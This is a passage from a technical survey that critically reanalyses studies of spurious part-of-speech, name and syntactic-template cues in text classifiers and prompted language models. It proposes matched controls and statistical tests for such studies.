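If a fifth of the words were nouns, this would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Nouns would then be less common in the successful deletions than in deletions generally, the opposite of what Samadi and Sullivan inferred. One can also solve the formula for the share of the text at which chance alone would produce each of their percentages.

| Category | Successful deletions with at least one | Share of the text that would produce this by chance |
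|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 81.7% | 15.6% |
| Verbs | 77.5% | 13.9% |
| Pronouns | 68.8% | 11.0% |
| Adjectives | 68.4% | 10.9% |

A category is over-represented among the successes only if its real share of the text is smaller than the figure in the last column. The ratio in *CausaLM* implies that adjectives make up about 12% of the text, so ten random words would include at least one adjective about 73% of the time. The observed rate is slightly lower, at 68.4%. This check is rough because the two samples of film reviews differ, but it provides no evidence that deleting adjectives did more harm than deleting other words.

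The number of successes also exaggerates the amount of evidence. With 100 copies of each review, 12,873 successes could come from as few as 129 reviews, those the network was least sure about. If those reviews happened to contain many verbs, verbs would look important even if the network did not rely on them. Comparing deletions within each review would solve both this problem and the missing base rate. This would mean calculating, for each review, the error rate among the copies that lost an adjective and among those that did not, then averaging the differences across reviews.

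In *FastWordBug*, Goodman, Lv and Wang (2020) found the most influential word in each of 200 texts, counted how often each part of speech appeared among those words, and used the counts as weights when choosing which words to misspell. They similarly did not divide the counts by how common each part of speech is.

Samadi and Sullivan also ran a targeted test, limited to nouns, verbs and adjectives. They trained a second network to predict which deletions would fool the classifier, generated 10,000 candidates from 100 reviews, and kept the 100 most promising. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when the deletions could come from any of the three categories.

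| Words removed | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 1% | 54% | 85% | 81% |
| 5% | 73% | 70% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 58% | 18% |
| 15% | 61% | 43% | 15% |

Deleting more words did more harm on Amazon and Yelp but not on IMDB, where the smallest deletion had the largest effect. Samadi and Sullivan take this to mean that a few critical words matter more than the number deleted. The search could also explain it, because the 100 chosen texts may include many copies of the same few reviews. Each deletion rate also produced a new selection, so results at different rates may come from different reviews.

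The low accuracies show that a search can find damaging deletions, but they don't measure how much the classifier depends on the three categories on average. To show that nouns, verbs and adjectives matter more than other parts of speech, the researchers would have had to run the same search on the others, such as adverbs and pronouns. The number of deleted words also varied, which complicates their comparisons between single categories. In one review, the 1% setting removed one adjective or four nouns.

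### A matched control

A matched control compares removing adjectives with removing the same number of other words from the same text. Suppose an analyst takes 100 reviews, each with at least three adjectives, and makes two copies of each, deleting three random adjectives from one copy and three random words of other kinds from the other. Deleting adjectives flips the prediction for 24 reviews, and deleting other words flips it for 6, including 4 of those 24.

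| | Flips without three other words | Does not flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips without three adjectives | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Does not flip | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The 78 reviews that responded in the same way to both edits can't show which edit matters more. That leaves 22 reviews, of which 20 flipped only without the adjectives and 2 only without the other words. If the category made no difference, each of the 22 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction:

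*p* = 2 × (1 + 22 + 231) / 2²² = 508 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.0001

The three numbers in brackets count the ways 22 tosses can give zero, one or two heads. Chance is a poor explanation for such a split, so this classifier depends more on three adjectives than on three other words. The flip rates differ by 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 26. The 6% flip rate for other words estimates the effect of deleting any three words. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed that effect to adjectives.

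The choice of control words affects the result. Many of the other words in a review are function words such as "the", "of" and "it", so the comparison above might show only that adjectives matter more than function words. A stricter control would use nouns and verbs that are about as rare as the deleted adjectives and that the tokenizer splits into about as many pieces. Drawing several control sets for each review shows how much the result varies from one set to another.

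*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) shows how much a control can change the interpretation of a removal experiment. It removed information about emotions from the internal representations of two models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. On 600 SST-2 sentences, this lowered accuracy by only 0.66 and 0.57 points more than removing random information of matched size, averaged over 50 random draws. Neither difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment changed the models rather than the text, but the same comparison can be made when deleting words.

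Good controls may be uncommon. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a paper about models that learn from tables, examined 25 published comparisons in which researchers altered or removed a meaningful component of the input. In 18 of them, the researchers explicitly claimed that the component helped prediction. Only one of those 18 had a control that removed the component's meaning and kept everything else the same. Eleven clearly did not, and six were reported in too little detail to tell. The sample was too small and selective to estimate how often such controls are missing in research on text.

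As with single-word edits, someone still has to read the 24 flipped reviews, because some may have lost the only words that stated an opinion.

### Nouns in news items

For topic classifiers, much of the evidence about parts of speech comes from adversarial attacks, which search for small edits that make a classifier fail. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the CLARE attack in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*. CLARE masks part of a text, uses a language model to generate words that fit, and chooses the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label. It can replace a word, insert one or merge two into one. On 1,000 AG News items, it succeeded against a fine-tuned BERT 79% of the time while changing about 6% of the tokens.

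Nouns accounted for 64% of the replaced words, adjectives for 17% and verbs for 7%. Li and colleagues suggest that topic classifiers rely heavily on characteristic nouns. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't give the share of nouns in the news items. Nouns would be over-represented among the replaced words by a factor of 1.6 if they made up 40% of the words in the items, but by a factor of only 1.07 if they made up 60%.

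The edits mostly seem to have preserved the topic. Human judges agreed with the dataset's label for 68% of the edited items, compared with 71% of the originals. In one item about the telephone company Sprint, CLARE replaced "the chipmaker" with "Qualcomm" and "live television" with "cable television", and the prediction changed from Sci/Tech to Business. The item already named Qualcomm, so the edits added no new company, but it is unclear which edit changed the prediction.

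The part-of-speech breakdown of changed words also depends on the attack. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, counted the changed words on AG News for ten methods, and the table shows five of them.

| Attack | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 68% | 9% | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| PWWS | 54% | 9% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
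| TextFooler | 31% | 10% | 39% | 10% | 10% |
| BAE | 30% | 14% | 13% | 41% | 2% |
| RJA-MMR | 22% | 17% | 13% | 17% | 31% |

Ni and colleagues conclude that all the methods focus heavily on nouns, but in four of the ten methods, another category was larger. All ten used the same dataset, so the differences must come largely from how each attack chooses words and finds replacements. An attack that uses a synonym dictionary can't replace a name that has no synonyms, however much the classifier depends on it. A high percentage for a category therefore partly reflects how easy its words are to replace.

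### Masking and swapping names

Masking every name avoids having to find suitable replacements. In the study of simplified news sentences described earlier, Anschütz and colleagues replaced each name with the word "NAME" in both the original sentence and its simplified version. This made predictions more stable for fake news and emotion but less stable for topic, which they suspect became more ambiguous without the names.

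Because both versions were masked, the experiment does not show how often masking the names changed a sentence's prediction. To measure that, one would compare each original sentence with a copy that has its names masked and, as a control, with a copy that has the same number of common nouns masked.

The alternative is to swap each name for another. *What's in a Name?* (2020) tested BERT this way on four tasks. In one of them, BERT predicts whether two sentences have the same meaning. After correcting the program's name tags by hand, the researchers tried up to 50 other company names in each of 218 sentence pairs. For 86.8% of the pairs, the prediction stayed the same under every swap.

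That measure is strict, since one unusual name is enough to make a pair count as unstable. The other 13.2% of pairs might each have changed under one of the 50 swaps or all of them, so the average flip rate per swap could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 13%. Comparing tasks also requires trying the same number of names per item, but the researchers tried only ten for question answering, where swapping people's names hardly affected performance.

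The next table shows name swaps in "Microsoft sponsors Seattle marathon", with invented scores. Each score is the classifier's score for Sports minus its score for Sci/Tech, so a negative number means the Sci/Tech score is higher.

| Headline | Score | Preferred label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Microsoft sponsors Seattle marathon" | −0.4 | Sci/Tech | Sports |
| "Google sponsors Seattle marathon" | −0.2 | Sci/Tech | Sports |
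| "Heineken sponsors Seattle marathon" | 1.7 | Sports | Sports |
| "Microsoft sponsors Leeds marathon" | 0.1 | Sports | Sports |
| "Heineken sponsors Leeds marathon" | 2.2 | Sports | Sports |
| "Microsoft sponsors Seattle software conference" | −4.8 | Sci/Tech | Sci/Tech |

Replacing Microsoft with Google hardly changes the score, while replacing it with a brewer raises the score by 2.1. This suggests that the classifier uses the company's association with technology and not the name itself. A test that swapped technology companies only with each other would not have shown this. Replacing Seattle with Leeds raises the score by only 0.5 but also flips the prediction, so the city and the company would count equally in a flip rate. Masking both names would give their total effect, 2.6 if the mask is neutral, without showing that most of it comes from Microsoft.

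Changing the marathon to a software conference lowers the score by 4.4, so the classifier does respond to the event. But it gives the names too much weight when they conflict with the event. The classifier has four labels, so the World and Business scores are also worth checking, because a brewer's name might well push the headline towards Business.

### When a category carries the meaning

A part of speech can predict the label because its words express what the label is about, or because it is more common in texts with one label. *CausaLM* created the second situation deliberately by leaving out some reviews so that the proportion of adjectives was correlated with sentiment. The correlation was 0.056 in the balanced version of the data, 0.4 in a moderately biased version and 0.76 in a strongly biased one. A classifier could do well on the strongly biased version just by counting adjectives,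 but in the balanced version their number is nearly useless and the classifier has to learn which adjectives express praise.

Deleting every adjective would affect both kinds of classifier, so that test can't distinguish them. More selective edits can:

| Edit | Classifier that uses the opinions | Classifier that counts adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "dull" with "superb" | Changes its prediction | Does not respond |
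| Delete neutral adjectives such as "new" and "Danish" | Does not respond | Moves towards the label with fewer adjectives |
| Replace "is dull" with "is a waste of an evening" | Does not respond | Moves towards the label with fewer adjectives |

A part of speech is relevant to the task if the prediction changes when edits to its words change the correct label, and stays the same when they don't. It is merely correlated with the label if the prediction also changes when the correct label doesn't. Few parts of speech will fit entirely into either group. Adjectives include both "dull" and "animated", and proper nouns include the names of both events and sponsors. In "Rolex sponsors Wimbledon", a good topic classifier should change its prediction if "Davos" replaces "Wimbledon", because the event is now an economic forum instead of a tennis tournament, but not if "Heineken" replaces "Rolex".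 Masking every proper noun would combine the two effects.

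## Testing prompted language models with part-of-speech patterns

Many people now classify text by giving a large language model an instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", without fine-tuning it. Some of the earlier methods don't work in this setting. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how often a word occurs with a label. People who use a closed model can't compute its gradients, so they can't use integrated gradients. They can still delete and swap words, because this requires only the model's output. But the input now includes an instruction, and the instruction's wording may also affect the label.

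Even irrelevant wording in a prompt can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions about tone, persona or ritual that avoided all vocabulary related to the task. They kept the instructions that gave the highest accuracy and had the model vary them over three rounds. On seven reasoning and question-answering benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% with these instructions, 68% with instructions from a program that optimises relevant wording, and 60% with a standard request to reason step by step. On three smaller models, the irrelevant instructions did slightly worse than the best alternative.

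The benchmark questions still specified the task, so the instruction didn't have to. Even so, a change in accuracy after rewording an instruction doesn't show which property of the wording caused it, and this makes it hard to support any claim that a model responds to one particular property, such as the order of the parts of speech.

### Cues planted in the examples

A prompt can also contain a few labelled examples, and these can introduce a spurious cue without any training. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, using GPT-2 and OPT, a family of models from 2022. They put four labelled examples in each prompt and added a neutral word, or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one label. They then added the same cue to test texts with the other label. The table gives the results for OPT on SST-2 and on a set of product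 reviews.

| Model size (parameters) | SST-2 accuracy without the cue | Drop with the word, SST-2 | Drop with the sentence, SST-2 | Drop with the sentence, product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 90% | 6 points | 22 points | 50 points |
| 2.7 billion | 86% | 1 point | 27 points | 59 points |
| 6.7 billion | 94% | 9 points | 24 points | 49 points |
| 13 billion | 96% | 21 points | 34 points | 35 points |

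The drops appeared only when the cue was in both the examples and the test texts. Accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points when the cue was only in the examples, and by less than 4 when it was only in the test texts. In prompts with eight examples, planting the cue in one example lowered accuracy more than planting it in four.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on planted cues. The largest OPT model had the largest drops on SST-2, but the trend is uneven, and on product reviews the same model had the smallest drop with the planted sentence.

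Someone could introduce such a cue by accident, for instance by writing a prompt in which both positive examples are about Spielberg's films. To look for one, Tang and colleagues masked the prompt's words one at a time and measured the change in performance, which gave the planted word a high score. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) adds a useful control for such experiments by replacing the example texts with neutral factual statements while keeping the prompt's format. This helps separate the effect of the examples' content from the effect of the layout.

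### Syntactic templates

A syntactic template is a sequence of part-of-speech tags that is common in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. Different sequences are common in different kinds of text. Chantal Shaib, who studies these templates, told MIT that in news, for example, a model learns how writers structure their sentences as well as what the sentences mean.

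Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, investigated whether language models use templates as cues. They call a subject area or task a domain, and a template *t* is spuriously predictive of a domain *d* if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

*P*(*t* | *d*) ≫ *P*(*t*)

A model might then recognise the domain from the template and answer accordingly, without attending to the meaning. To detect this, Shaib and colleagues ask the same question in five settings.

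| Setting | Example | Keeps the tag sequence | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Where is Paris located?" | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | "Where is Paris undefined?" | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | No | Yes |

A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may have recognised the template of a geography question, or it may associate Paris with France. Shaib and colleagues test each item with a template from its own domain (in-domain) and one from another domain (cross-domain), because the two explanations predict different patterns of accuracy.

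| Explanation | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| The model understands the task | High when the meaning is intact, low otherwise | The same |
| It memorised pairs such as Paris and France | High in every setting | High in every setting |
| It links certain words to the domain | High for exact and synonym, low for antonym and disfluent | Low |
| It links the template to the domain | High for exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Low |

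The disfluent setting is the most informative of the five, because it keeps the tags and replaces nearly everything else.

### Training a model on templates

In a controlled experiment, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open family of models, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own template, which connected two things without specifying how. The template for countries was "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". The model then had to complete such sentences. The table gives in-domain and cross-domain accuracy for the versions of OLMo-2 that already had instruction training.

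| Setting | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Using another domain's template cut accuracy by 37 to 54 points in the first three settings. The versions without instruction training had similar drops. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned to link syntax to domain. They also conclude that syntax can override meaning, because reversing the meaning in the antonym setting made almost no difference to in-domain accuracy.

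The models learned to use the template as a cue, but the training data contained few other cues. Every template expresses the same vague connection, so the meaning of the sentence doesn't indicate whether to name a country, a capital or a continent. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter model completed a sentence about the United Kingdom with "London" in-domain and "England" cross-domain. The second answer counted as an error, although the United Kingdom is associated with England. The experiment doesn't show that a model would follow the template if the sentence contained a clear instruction.

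The antonym result is also weaker than it looks. The antonym version of the country template reads "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with". Lacking detachment from something means being connected to it, so "lack" and "detachment" largely cancel, and the original answer is still reasonable.

The low disfluent scores also cast doubt on whether the cue was the tag sequence at all. If it had been, the disfluent sentences should have worked nearly as well as the others, but in-domain accuracy on them was only 13% to 24%. The models may have recognised a frame of function words instead. The country template's synonym and antonym versions keep function words such as "is", "to" and "a" in place, whereas the disfluent version ("operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under") keeps only "to".

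### Templates in models already trained

Shaib and colleagues also tested models as their developers released them. They took templates from FlanV2, a collection of training data made by inserting texts into fixed instructions, and applied them to several tasks, including Sentiment140, in which the model labels tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The table gives in-domain and cross-domain accuracy.

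| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.25 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.57 |

The researchers interpret the drops in the synonym column as evidence that even large commercial models rely on a link between syntax and domain. However, "in-domain" means something different here than in the controlled experiment. They didn't know which templates a model had seen with which texts, so they used the model's own answers to decide which templates were in-domain. If a model labelled a tweet correctly with the exact wording of templates 1, 2 and 4, those three counted as in-domain for that tweet, and templates 3 and 5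 counted as cross-domain.

This split can produce a drop by itself. Suppose that half of the tweets are easy, and the model labels them correctly under 80% of all wordings, whatever the syntax. The other half are hard, and it labels them correctly under 20%. With five templates, an easy tweet contributes on average four in-domain prompts and one cross-domain prompt, and a hard tweet contributes one and four. The expected accuracy on a new wording, such as the synonym version, is then

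in-domain: (4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.68

cross-domain: (1 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.32

Shaib and colleagues left out texts that a model got right under every template. Doing the same here would lower the first figure to 0.62. The drop would still be 0.30, close to GPT-4o's 0.33, in a model that does not use syntax. It occurs because the in-domain group contains more of the easy tweets.

The results in the paraphrase column fit this explanation. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell by 35 points for paraphrases, almost as much as the 37 points for synonyms. A paraphrase doesn't keep the tag sequence, so a syntactic cue doesn't obviously explain such a large drop.

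OLMo-2-7B is the most important case because it is the only one of the four models known to have trained on these data. In-domain, it scores 0.85 for synonyms but only 0.46 for antonyms and 0.15 for disfluent prompts. By Shaib and colleagues' own scheme, this looks more like a link between certain words and the domain than between syntax and the domain.

Their formal measure doesn't separate a model's use of syntax from its use of meaning well. It adds the average score on prompts that keep the meaning to the average on prompts that break it, then compares the in-domain and cross-domain totals. Using the accuracies in the table, OLMo-2-7B's total is 0.85 + (0.46 + 0.15)/2 = 1.16 in-domain and 0.48 + (0.33 + 0.14)/2 = 0.72 cross-domain. The synonym setting accounts for 0.37 of the 0.44 difference, but it keeps both syntax and meaning, so it can't show which one the model used.

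The results for Llama-4-Maverick are harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues describe its cross-domain performance as relatively unchanged, with drops of 3 points for synonyms and 4 for disfluent prompts, and suggest that it had memorised the answers. Those figures match the results for another task, E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations. On Sentiment140, however, the model's antonym score fell from 0.67 to 0.22 and its disfluent score from 0.83 to 0.56.

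Even those drops may be noise. Llama-4-Maverick's four in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of 1/6, and its four cross-domain scores are all multiples of 1/9, which would be expected if the groups contained only six and nine prompts. In that case, the antonym result is 4 of 6 in-domain against 2 of 9 cross-domain, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The group sizes could instead be larger multiples of six and nine, which would make the evidence stronger.

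The antonym setting also has a scoring problem. Its prompts include "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", but the tweet's original label still counts as correct. A literal answer would name a different label and be marked wrong. A model that gives the original label may have ignored "not" or assumed that such an odd question was a mistake.

On E-SNLI, GPT-4o's in-domain accuracy was 0.44 with synonyms and 0.89 with disfluent, nonsensical prompts. Both settings keep the part-of-speech sequence, so syntax can't explain the difference. Something else about the wording or the scoring must have had a large effect.

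A better test would decide on the groups before looking at any answers and compare wordings on the same tweets. For example, the instruction "How would the attitude of this tweet be labelled?" could be compared with two alternatives. "How might the tone of that post be described?" has the same tag sequence as the original and shares four words with it, while "What label describes the attitude of this tweet?" has a different sequence and shares five. Suppose that, over many tweets and many such sets of instructions, a model's answers to the original agree more often with its answers to the first alternative than with its answers to the second. Shared words probably wouldn't explain this, but the tag sequence might. Repeating the test with templates from another task would then show whether the model links the sequence to a domain.

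### Nouns and adjectives in old newspapers

A model may also handle a sentiment target differently depending on its part of speech. In *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs*, Dobranić, Munda and colleagues (2026) prompted GaMS3-12B, a language model adapted to Slovene, to label the sentiment expressed towards national and regional identities in Slovene newspapers from the decades around 1900. The model was right for 63.3% of 180 noun mentions, such as "Germans", and 74.9% of 191 adjective mentions, such as "German".

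The difference seems to depend more on what the words refer to than on grammar. The researchers counted every noun as a reference to a group of people, but two thirds of the adjectives described something else, as in "German politics". Accuracy on those adjectives was 78.6%. For the 65 adjectives that did refer to groups, as in "German army", the published figures imply 44 correct labels, or 68%. When only references to groups are counted, the gap between nouns and adjectives shrinks from 12 points to about 4, which could easily be chance with so few examples.

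Accuracy is also a poor measure for these data, because most mentions are neutral. The precision and recall figures imply that 72% of the noun mentions and 83% of the adjective mentions were neutral, so a program that labelled everything neutral would have been more accurate than the model on both. The model was weak at recognising praise, finding only 2 of 20 positive noun mentions and 10 of 20 positive adjective mentions.

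Dobranić and colleagues compared existing sentences without editing them. To test the effect of grammar directly, one could replace "the Germans" with "the German people" in a sentence and see whether the label changes.

### Tests on the models of 2026

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested syntactic templates on models released that year, on any reasoning model or on a topic classifier. Shaib and colleagues say they didn't investigate reasoning models. Recent work on sentiment uses other tests or older models. For example, *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026) rewrites posts to reverse their sentiment, and Ravuru and Srivastava searched for spurious patterns in BERT and RoBERTa.

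The nearest substitute is an experiment from November 2026 that deletes parts of speech. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They measured how much of its above-chance performance each model retained:

*R* = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before deletion − chance)

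With two labels, chance is 50%, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% gives an *R* of 50. The models kept most of their performance on SST-2, but the detailed results cover natural language inference. Without nouns, the seven language models that answered directly retained 36% to 70% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models.

The models might have memorised MNLI, or the remaining words might reveal the label. To find out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write new sentence pairs based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, and volunteers checked the labels. Some pairs followed MNLI's style, in which the second sentence often contains "not" or "never" when it contradicts the first. The others avoided such cues.

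| Words deleted | *R* on pairs in MNLI's style | *R* on pairs without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Without nouns, all eight models did better on the pairs in MNLI's style. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed "not" and "never", all seven models tested did worse on those pairs. Memorisation can't explain this, because the pairs were new. The reversal is good evidence that current models use function words as cues, although the two sets also differed in other ways, such as the length of the second sentence. The same design would work for sentiment, by writing new reviews with and without a suspected cue and then deleting the part of speech that carries it.

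Deleting words also pushed many models towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer for 52% of ordinary MNLI items and 87% of items without nouns. On its raw answers, it retained only 22% of its performance. To correct for this bias towards one answer, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all the items before choosing the highest-scoring one, which raised *R* to 49%.

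As an invented example of the correction, suppose that after the adjectives are removed, a model's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative" is −0.5 for a favourable review and −2.5 for a hostile one, so it labels both negative. Subtracting the average of −1.5 gives 1 and −1, which makes both labels correct. The scores still separated the two reviews, but the model's threshold had moved. This correction is safest when the labels are about equally common, because it tends to even out how often each label is predicted.

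Another recent comparison suggests that word choice affects language models more than syntax does. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on reworded multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, while changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive, lowered it by 1.64.

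However, some of the synonyms damaged the questions. In one about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of his theory. The synonym edits also changed words throughout each question, while the syntactic edits affected only main clauses. The 7.72 points therefore probably overstate the models' sensitivity to word choice. But the small effect of the syntactic edits is a reason to doubt that sentence structure often overrides meaning.

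It is unclear whether reasoning before answering would make a model less dependent on such cues. Grok 4.7, the only model in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study that reasoned first, was also the only one to retain about as much performance without nouns on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). But on the new sentence pairs, it also did better without nouns when the pairs were in MNLI's style. Typing errors are a different kind of perturbation, but reasoning seemed to worsen their effect. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop among the frontier systems tested.

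These questions can't be fully settled for closed models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could get answer scores from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not from Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, so they couldn't correct the results of the latter two for a shift towards one answer. They also couldn't rule out that the closed models had memorised MNLI, and they note that a provider may change the model behind an endpoint at any time. An auditor should therefore run the original and edited texts close together in time, record the date and model version, and rerun some of the original texts at the end. If the answers to the rerun texts have changed, the edits may not explain all of the difference between the results for the original and edited texts.

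## Retraining against a cue and testing on other data

Perturbation shows whether a classifier uses a cue. Retraining the classifier to rely less on that cue can help show whether the cue is spurious. If it is, the new classifier should lose little accuracy on the original kind of text and gain some on text from another source. If the cue is genuine, accuracy should fall on both.

A spurious cue still predicts the label in the original data, so a model retrained to ignore it normally loses some accuracy there. Grunenwald and colleagues put a colour word before every common function word in AG News items, using one colour for each topic. The colour matched the topic 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. They then trained the final layer of DistilBERT with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises reliance on cues whose link to the label varies between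 parts of the training data. On items similar to the training data, accuracy was 77% with IRM and 81% with ordinary training. On items where the colour always indicated the wrong topic, it was 80% with IRM and 42% with ordinary training.

The cue also has to fail in the other data, or removing it won't help. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) point out that a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews may fail for kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks.

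### Adding noise to the training reviews

Kaushik and colleagues tested the expected pattern on the 1,700 IMDB reviews that workers had rewritten to reverse the opinion. They treated the words the workers had changed as genuine cues. In the original reviews, they replaced either these words or the other words with random ones, then trained new classifiers on the altered reviews. The table shows accuracy on unaltered reviews, averaged over five runs. Guessing would score 50% on Yelp.

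| Words replaced in training | Support vector machine, IMDB | Support vector machine, Yelp | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 79.9% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| All the words that workers changed | 76.7% | 51.5% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| 30% of the other words | 86.9% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 85.1% |
| All the other words | 78.0% | 81.4% | 71.3% | 70.1% |

Without the genuine cues, the support vector machine still classified 77% of IMDB reviews correctly but did little better than chance on Yelp, so it must have learned cues that work only for films. BERT improved on Yelp when 30% of the words other than the genuine cues were replaced with random ones, but got much worse when all of them were. Many of those words are not spurious cues, and BERT needs some of them as context.

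A simple linear model explains why noise in a genuine cue makes a spurious one more attractive. Suppose that the label depends only on a genuine cue, and that a spurious cue is correlated with it through a common cause. If the classifier measures the genuine cue with an error of variance *v*, and every other variance and coefficient is 1, the best weights are

genuine cue: 3 / (3 + 2*v*)

spurious cue: *v* / (3 + 2*v*)

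With no measurement error, the weights are 1 and 0. At *v* = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at *v* = 3 they are equal. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a network's imperfect representation of a text acts like measurement error. A classifier that represents "dull" imperfectly can therefore predict better by also using "Spielberg".

They also repeated the experiment with words chosen by attribution. Replacing all the words that a gradient-based method had highlighted lowered BERT's accuracy on Yelp by only one point, compared with 31 points for the words that people had changed. The two sets of words may have differed in size, but the result is a reason not to rely on attribution alone to sort words into genuine and spurious.

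### Words that drift towards new neighbours

Chew and colleagues, who made "movie" a negative cue by filtering Amazon reviews, turned the change in its neighbours into a measurement:

spurious score = (1/*K*) Σ |*f*(*n*ᵢ) − *f*(*n*ᵢ′)|

Here *n*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ′ are the word's *K* = 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, and *f* is the probability of a positive label that a reference classifier, trained on unfiltered reviews, gives each neighbour on its own. "Movie" scored 67.4 after fine-tuning on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered ones. "Film", which was not filtered, scored 0.03 in both cases.

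The same drift occurs with natural cues. In SST-2, the neighbours of "spielberg" changed from similar names, such as "spiegel" and "rosenberg", to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable". But fine-tuning should move some words. If "dull" starts out near words for colours and ends up near "tedious", it will get a high score even though the classifier has learned something useful. Annotators judged 53% of the 50 highest-scoring words in SST-2 to be spurious, compared with 32% for the method of Wang and colleagues. The words they judged spurious included "not", which a sentiment classifier needs.

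To prevent the drift, Chew and colleagues tried four ways of keeping the network close to its pretrained state:

- **Frozen network:** train only the classification head.
- **Constrained outputs:** penalise changes in the direction of each token's internal representation.
- **Constrained parameters:** add a penalty proportional to Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², where θᵢ⁰ is the pretrained value of parameter θᵢ.
- **Prompt tuning:** freeze the network, then train the head and a set of extra vectors that influence how the network processes the text.

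They planted two cues, making every training review with "book" positive and every one with "movie" negative. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | Filtered test reviews | Unfiltered test reviews with "book" or "movie" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Frozen network | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Constrained outputs | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Constrained parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% |
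| Prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then a new head trained on unfiltered reviews | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered reviews | 94.8% | 95.6% |

Constraining the parameters lowered the score on the filtered reviews by 0.4 points and raised it on the unfiltered ones by 38 points, as expected for a spurious cue. It also did better than retraining the head on unfiltered data, which suggests that much of the damage was in the network's representation of the words.

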